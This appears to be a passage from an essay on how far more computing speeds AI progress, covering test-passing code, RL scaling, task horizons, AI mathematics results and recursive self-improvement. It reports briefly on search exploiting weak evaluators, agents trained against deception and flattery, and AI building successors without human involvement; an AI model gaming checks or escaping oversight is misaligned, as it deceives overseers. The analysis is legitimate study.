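The 56% also depends on having a test that identifies the right answer. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of lacking one on mathematics problems. When a small model made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 82.9% of the problems, and 10,000 attempts raised this to 98.4%. But when software had to pick the answer, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the same increase in attempts raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Programmers often face the same problem with a new bug, because nobody has yet written a test that detects it.

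### Weak tests put a ceiling on repeated attempts

A wrong program can pass an incomplete test suite. Li and colleagues estimated that in earlier collections of competition problems, 30 to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They cut that share to 4% in their own collection by adding tests.

Suppose that each attempt has a probability q of being correct and a probability f of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. Someone who keeps generating programs until one passes ends up with a correct program with probability

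q ÷ (q + f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If q is 2% and f is 1%, the accepted program is right two-thirds of the time, however many attempts it took. More computing only raises the chance that some program will pass.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect by accepting programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then checking them with a much larger set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Some couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computing power.

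Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm done by wrong programs. If an undetected bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, accepting a program is worthwhile only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Easy problems usually yield a correct program within a few attempts, so if no program passes the tests until the fiftieth attempt, the problem is probably hard and the program is more likely to be wrong. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free, and could be zero for a weak model when bugs were very harmful. People supplied the tests in this experiment, and tests that a language model writes for itself may be better or worse.

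### Reinforcement learning and its S-shaped curve

Instead of throwing failed attempts away, a developer can train on the difference between the failures and the successes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time finding out how much this helps. Most of their runs used mathematics problems with checkable answers. They fitted the success rate R on unused problems to

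R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. The best method they found had a ceiling of 61% and, in one set of runs, a B of about 2. For a model that starts at 30%, an invented figure, this gives:

| Computing as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain | Success rate |
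|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 30.3% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 32.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 60.7% |

Almost all of the improvement occurs within a hundredfold range of computing. A developer who stops early may conclude that the method doesn't work, while continuing too long wastes money. In pre-training, the rate of improvement changes much more gradually.

The ceiling depends on the method and the model. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 52% to 61%. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that adjust the parameters run different software, and small rounding differences between them disrupt the training. Shorter numbers make chips faster, but here they lowered the ceiling. Longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement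 learning.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of a training run, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000 hours. When they trained a model on mathematics and code together, its success rate on each followed a fitted curve. But the curves forecast success only on new problems from the same collections as the training problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second version on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Curves fitted to the first 200 training steps predicted the mathematics scores well up to step 350, but predictions for programming were much less reliable. Over those first 200 steps, the S-shaped curve was nearly indistinguishable from a straight line against the logarithm of computing, so early measurements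 couldn't show how close the scores were to their ceiling.

Reinforcement learning can also make repeated attempts less useful. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions by their basic strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies across 16 attempts at a question from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest falls in programming. On one question, the number fell from three to one.

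For example, a model might solve one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. If training changes these rates to 60% and zero, the average success rate for a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 30%. But with a thousand attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both at least once, while the trained model will solve only the first. Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics, where training raised success with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised both. About 13% of the trained model's answers also used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts, although a larger sample might have contained it.

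### Toby Ord's doubts about the cost

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, doubts that reinforcement learning can keep delivering large gains at a reasonable price. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. Raising a score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much inference computing. He extrapolated that the same rise through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training.

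Part of the difficulty is that a developer learns little from each attempt. In pre-training, every token comes with a right answer, but in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail test, a whole attempt yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. In Khatri's experiments, an attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens. If only 2% of attempts pass, the average falls to 0.14 bits. Each bit requires more computing as programming tasks get longer.

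The early growth also required unusually little computing. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only 3.75% as much computing as its pre-training. Increasing that amount tenfold would raise the total computing used for training by about a third. A second tenfold increase would then multiply the total by about 3.5.

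Ord argues convincingly about how much computing each bit of information takes, but less convincingly about how much the bit is worth. A bit about which of a model's own programs works may be worth far more than a bit about the next word on a web page. His figures also come from a few charts for one mathematics test, and Khatri's results show that a better method can raise the limit on performance without more computing. Still, developers can't repeat the early increases, which took little computing, and future gains will depend more on better methods and on the general growth of computing.

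### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model may finish much faster than a person would.

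| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are closer to four months.

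METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many shorter tasks and many longer ones, including some that the model usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set took people eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at most of those, one or two odd results can move the estimate by many hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to find skilled people to spend days on each.

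A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that somebody can safely hand over 12 hours of work, since the model fails half the time. Ord suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that models might fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work. Success on a task of t minutes would then be

0.5^(t ÷ T)

where T is the 50% horizon. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a T of 289 minutes. Success would fall to 80% at

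289 × log(0.8) ÷ log(0.5) ≈ 93 minutes

METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The model was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and more reliable on long ones. At four times the 50% horizon, or about 19 hours, a constant failure rate gives 6% success, while an S-shaped curve through METR's two points gives about 31%.

Uneven difficulty probably explains this, as it does for repeated attempts. A half-hour task may contain an obstacle the model can't get past, while a day-long task may be routine throughout. Models can also notice and correct some of their own mistakes, so a long task gives them more chances to recover as well as to fail. For a user who needs high reliability, the 80% figure, which was less than a tenth of the 50% one, matters more.

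### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that people checked for fairness, taken from the same source as SWE-bench Lite. For about a year and a half it was the standard test for programming models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer considered the benchmark useful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

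OpenAI examined 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer could solve any of these problems as described and still fail, for example by giving a function a reasonable name that differs from the one the test expects. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems, so the models could pass by reproducing memorized details that the descriptions left out.

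HumanEval's weak tests inflated models' scores. These faulty tests lowered scores on this benchmark, while the leaked problems raised them. Nobody can simply subtract these errors from one another, so a difference of two or three points between the best models on this benchmark is weak evidence of which one writes better programs.

### Does it save programmers time?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for years, and the trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

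The trial measured only one kind of work, with models from early 2025. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, so they had little to gain from a quick explanation of unfamiliar code. But the mistaken estimates are a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them.

METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considers the figures unreliable because many participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the true time saving was larger.

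Faster programming doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. MIT Sloan describes their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before:

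0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

Each release now takes 77% of the old time, so a team can produce 30% more of them. If writing code became instantaneous, the team could produce only about 56% more than it originally did. This assumes that writing code took 36% of the old time, a figure that was chosen to fit and that nobody measured. More activity also isn't the same as more speed, since some of the extra code may be of little use. But the calculation shows why faster code generation has a limited effect as long as people do the rest of the work.

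### The work that tests don't cover

Much of the work of programming comes before anyone writes code. A customer who asks for "a simpler booking page" may not know what is wrong with the current one. The programmer has to ask questions, show a draft and find out which old features people still depend on. A model can produce ten versions of the page in minutes, but somebody has to decide which one the customer wanted, and a test suite can't check that choice.

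Many existing programs also have few tests. A company can have a model write some, but if the model's code is based on a mistaken idea of what the program is for, its tests will be based on the same mistake and the code will pass them. Security is a particular problem, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test.

People therefore still read important changes before accepting them. If a reviewer can check 500 lines an hour and a model writes 5,000, nine-tenths of the code has to wait or be accepted unread. AI can help review code too, but two models with similar training may overlook the same mistake.

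Maintenance problems take the longest to appear. Stroebl and colleagues found that incorrect programs that passed weak tests tended to be harder to read, with worse names and formatting. Even a correct program can be so tangled that a small change two years later takes a week. Reinforcement learning can reward a program within seconds for passing its tests, but a developer who wanted to reward programs for being easy to maintain would have to wait years to find out or find a reliable way to predict it.

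## Doing original research

As with writing programs, faster chips help research most when a machine can check the results. AI systems have recently made major progress on mathematics that can be checked this way, but their record is much weaker on research that needs experiments or expert judgement.

### Searching for better programs

In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which looks for mathematical discoveries by improving a program over many rounds. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on longer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explain the loop:

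1. A person writes a simple starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores each candidate.
2. The software picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
5. If the program works and scores well, the software adds it to the collection and goes back to step 2.

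The software also keeps programs that differ from the best one so far, often in separate groups called islands. Without these programs, the search might only make small changes to one idea.

One of FunSearch's successes is easiest to explain with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as color, with three possible values each, so there are 81 cards. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows how large a collection without a set can be. The largest known had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

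FunSearch found the 512 cards by writing short programs that ranked all 6,561 cards. A fixed routine then added cards in that order, skipping any that would complete a set. Each program's score was the number of cards in its final collection.

More computing buys more rounds. If scoring a program takes a minute, 100 processors need a week to score a million programs, about as many as FunSearch typically tried, and 1,000 processors need 17 hours. But later rounds bring fewer improvements. If every program were an independent random draw, a search of n programs would set a new record about

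ln n + 0.58

times. That gives 14 records in the first million programs and only two or three more in the next nine million. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can do better because each round starts from earlier successes, which makes the collection of good programs as important as the number of attempts.

A better language model can also reduce the number of rounds needed. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report that their system needed only thousands of programs, while FunSearch had used millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Other researchers have since built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method doesn't depend entirely on one company's private models.

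### What a bad scoring rule does

Suppose the task is to find a curve that never drops below zero, and the evaluator checks 1,000 evenly spaced points. A program can then get a high score with a curve that dips below zero between those points. If one program in 100,000 uses this trick, a search of 1,000 programs has only a 1% chance of finding it, but a search of a million almost certainly will. The software then keeps the flawed curve as its best result and builds on it, so more computing has made the answer worse.

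HumanEval's weak test suites caused the same difficulty. In research, however, people may discover some of their requirements only when they see an answer that fails to meet them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. Faster chips would have shortened each search, but the experts would still have had to work out what was wrong with the results.

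### FrontierMath and the Erdős problems

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it appeared in July 2025, and the best system solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish between the leading systems.

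The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, where an answer from a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. The checking software accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the original statement without extra assumptions. Otherwise, a system could have redefined a term so that the conjecture became trivially true.

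Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various settings. Across all attempts it settled five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
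| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, concerns collections of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a collection is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

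### What the extra $200,000 bought

The main run cost roughly $20,000 at the intended limit and settled two conjectures, or $10,000 for each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and settled five, or $44,000 for each. Taken at face value, the three extra conjectures cost about $67,000 each.

This is weak evidence about returns to spending, because the extra attempts did not follow fixed rules and some of the money went on settling the same conjectures again. The main run also underestimated costs. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's, which were about half as high. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572, and Astra disproved problem 1 for $405 in the same run. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this success because it was over the limit. If it is included and the failures are counted at their actual cost, the run settled three conjectures for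 about $37,000, which makes the further spending look even less productive.

The successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the $220,000. Nearly all the rest was spent on failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures, and all 172 failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that many failures would be unlikely unless the chance was below about 2%. Some of the conjectures may be much easier than others, but three more attempts at each would probably settle few of them. A cheap way to predict which conjectures could be settled this way would have saved almost all the money.

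Requiring a formal proof also adds work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of a conjecture about distances between points, which an OpenAI model settled in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof could cite a theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A system might therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before formalising it.

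*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. A newer OpenAI model produced many of the solutions. On this set, using a better model seems to have achieved more than spending eleven times as much on the old one, although OpenAI has not released a matching record of its costs and failures.

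### Checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that newer model's results on 6 October 2026, as 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 234 problems, roughly 6% of those attempted.

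The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, each claimed full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. But the three-hour average covers only the published results, and failures may have taken longer. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat such claims as unverified until outsiders can run the model and repeat the results.

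The state of the checking in late November was as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Formal proof in Lean | About 42% of the main results |
| Withdrawn by OpenAI | 3 manuscripts |
| Revised by OpenAI | 14 manuscripts |

By the first figure, about 216 of the 372 main results have no formal proof. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign in one undermined the other two, which relied on it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from 29 November, still gives the 42% figure and mentions no further withdrawals. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

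Even with a formal proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original question (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed this for OpenAI's formal results as a whole. They were less worried about the result on the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, because its statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition.

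A formal proof can also differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, so the result probably stands, but mathematicians who read the paper may be studying a different proof.

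Human review is much slower. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. The proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, remained unchecked in late November, according to a Financial Times article summarised by 72news.ru (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof.

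### A proof with 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of the zeta function and would determine very precisely how irregularly primes can be spaced. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. He says in the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that a printed version would be too long for any person to check.

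The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs, including two whose reliability has been formally proved. An error would have to go undetected by all of these programs.

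By contrast, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Computers can check proofs thousands of times longer than people can read, and faster chips will raise that limit. But mathematicians may need months to learn which ideas made Alpöge's proof work and whether they help with other problems.

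A proof checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that were missing from Bloom's website. Finding them was useful, but the proofs could have passed every formal check without adding anything new to mathematics.

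Later results are harder to dismiss. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had settled ten open problems, including a long-standing question about whether certain infinite groups exist. The key step in that proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American. People often do research this way too, so borrowing ideas doesn't make the theorem less new. But it suggests that some of the progress comes from persistently combining known methods, work that especially benefits from more computing.

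### Research that no program can score

Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by building small research tasks with automatic scores. METR's RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven such tasks, including making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. The team compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had a total of two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. At eight hours the people were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could try many things quickly but gained less from extra time. The agents used 2024 models, and today's models can work on a task for much longer.

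In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an automatic score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The people who had written the papers graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the answers could not have leaked into the training data, and the graders knew the questions unusually well.

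The agents made little real progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Writing code wasn't what held the agents back, since they did all the engineering without human help. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and authors might prefer their own approach to a different one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) got a much better result when they asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed training methods and data and could test them on benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' other abilities. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

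In the same study, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the AI agents' best. The researchers had to propose a method in one go, while the agents could use the benchmarks to improve theirs, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with equal computing and equal chances to experiment. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not help.

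These two studies are compatible. Chen Yueh-Han's agents had a measurable target, much as AlphaEvolve did, while the agents in the other study had to work out what would count as a good answer. The agents' success also depends on whether deception on a benchmark is the same as deception in real use.

Outside computing, an announcement by Anthropic in September 2026 led to a dispute about credit. Reuters reported the company's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in the New York Times, then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work as claimed, but not how much of the idea came from the model. To judge that, an outsider would need a record of what the model had been told.

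### How AI companies measure their own automation

OpenAI and Anthropic say that AI already does a substantial part of their research. Their figures come from inside the companies:

| Company | Claim | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (September 2026) | It has an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days | People choose the priorities and direct the work |
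| Anthropic (September 2026) | Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | People supervise, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Anthropic (June 2026) | Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May | Code is only one part of research |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI could fairly call such a system an intern, but its staff can't yet let it work unsupervised for a day.

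Ramez Naam is less favourable in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He considers results on OpenAI's real research tasks to be flat, although other scores have risen. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, which come from a different company and measure who does the work. If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time at all, and everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI's share of the work can therefore rise rapidly while the pace of discovery rises modestly. To find out how large the gain is, outsiders need measurements of finished research under rules that the companies don't set.

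### Why a whole project speeds up less than its parts

Research projects have the same limit as software releases, because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose that a project takes ten months. Reading, programming and analysis take eight of them, and the researchers spend the other two waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes

8 ÷ 10 + 2 = 2.8 months

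and is 3.6 times as fast as before. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take two months, so it could never become more than five times as fast.

In one real example, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That calculation evidently took up only about 5% of training time. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses of AlphaEvolve, such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. Novikov and colleagues say that the scheduling method recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Such gains are worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but it would take many of them to make AI progress noticeably faster.

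**Choosing questions.** A search like FunSearch starts with a person's question and a way to score answers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the key intermediate statements in his work than to prove them. It also helps to know that an answer is within reach. After Astra settled the question about infinite groups, two other models did so in ordinary chats, according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

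AI may already be taking over some of this work. Infobae's November article reports that several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had generated some of the questions in the company's release, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, a model that produces thousands of questions still needs a way to find the few worth pursuing.

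A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however fast the computers are. A simulation can replace some experiments, but researchers first need experiments to check that it is accurate. Faster hardware helps more in AI research, where many experiments are computer programs.

Scarce computing limits how many research ideas can be tested. A laboratory with 10,000 chips that tests each new training method on 1,000 chips for a week can run ten trials a week. If AI produces 100 ideas a week instead of ten, 90 have to wait, and the laboratory gains only if it can pick out the better ones. The AI researchers also need chips to run.

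This is a modern version of Hanson's question to Moravec about how people and computers combine. That debate used the production function R^b × M^a, where R is the number of researchers and M is the computing available to each. If total computing is fixed, ten times as many researchers multiply the number of successful trials by 10^(b − a). With invented values of 0.7 for b and 0.4 for a, ten times as many AI researchers would only double the number of successful trials. Nobody has measured these exponents well enough to predict what will happen in a real laboratory.

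**Expert review.** Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which 30 experts reviewed 39 AI solutions, with two or three experts for each. Reviewing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts the same way would take about 1,800 reviews. At a week per review, that is about 35 years of work for one person, or a year for 35 of the few people who understand the subjects. Machine-checked proofs remove part of this work, and AI could help explain the proofs, but most sciences have no equivalent of proof-checking software such as Lean.

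Automated review may fail without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some research on making AI systems safe involves questions that both people and AI judge badly. Reviewers could then approve a convincing result that contains a serious error. More computing power would produce more such results, and perhaps more confidence in them, without correcting the errors.

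*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, examines how much research it takes to keep up a steady rate of progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings over that period, so each took on average around 14% more research effort than the one before.

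If AI suddenly made research effort ten times as large, and the pace of chip progress rose in proportion, it would at first be ten times as fast. But because each doubling takes 14% more effort than the last, the pace would return to its original level after about 17 doublings. Chip progress can't be extrapolated that far with any confidence, but the calculation shows why a one-time gain in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. To keep the higher pace, AI has to keep improving quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty.

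### Can AI research sustain itself?

Better AI could speed up AI research, which could then produce still better AI, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another.

A simple case has only one loop. Suppose that AI which is 10% better raises research output by 6%, an elasticity of 0.6, and that 10% more research output makes AI 5% better, an elasticity of 0.5. Their product is 0.3. An initial improvement of 10% then brings another 3%, then 0.9%, and so on, adding up to about 14%:

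10% ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14%

The loop helps, but it dies out without further outside effort. If the product were 1 or more, each round would bring at least as much improvement as the last, and progress could sustain itself. Real AI research has several loops, because AI can also design chips, produce training data and earn money to buy more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad ability, since AI might become very good at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. That possibility is consistent with both Chen Yueh-Han's results, which involved clear targets, and the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

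Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more confident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The Decoder reported in May 2026 that his colleague Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. Both work for a company that sells AI, but they also see internal results that outsiders can't. Amodei's statement is compatible with the rough calculation, because self-improvement can be happening and still be too weak to sustain itself.

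Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, doubts that even full automation would be enough for a very rapid takeoff. His July 2026 report for Epoch AI is titled *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. If a discovery needs 20 trials in sequence and each takes a month, a million AI researchers still need 20 months, unless they can shorten the trials or find a route with fewer steps. Faster chips shorten the trials that run on computers, but adding more of the same chips may not.

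The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after Cunningham's paper. Understanding AI suggests that this kind of mathematical skill could speed up AI progress, because improving AI models involves similar mathematical work. It also suggests that the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A proof can be checked definitively, while a new training method may work in a small trial and fail in a large one. If AI becomes able to predict from small trials which methods will work at full scale, laboratories will need fewer expensive experiments, and the loop in which AI helps improve AI will become considerably stronger.

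## How much of the improvement comes from hardware

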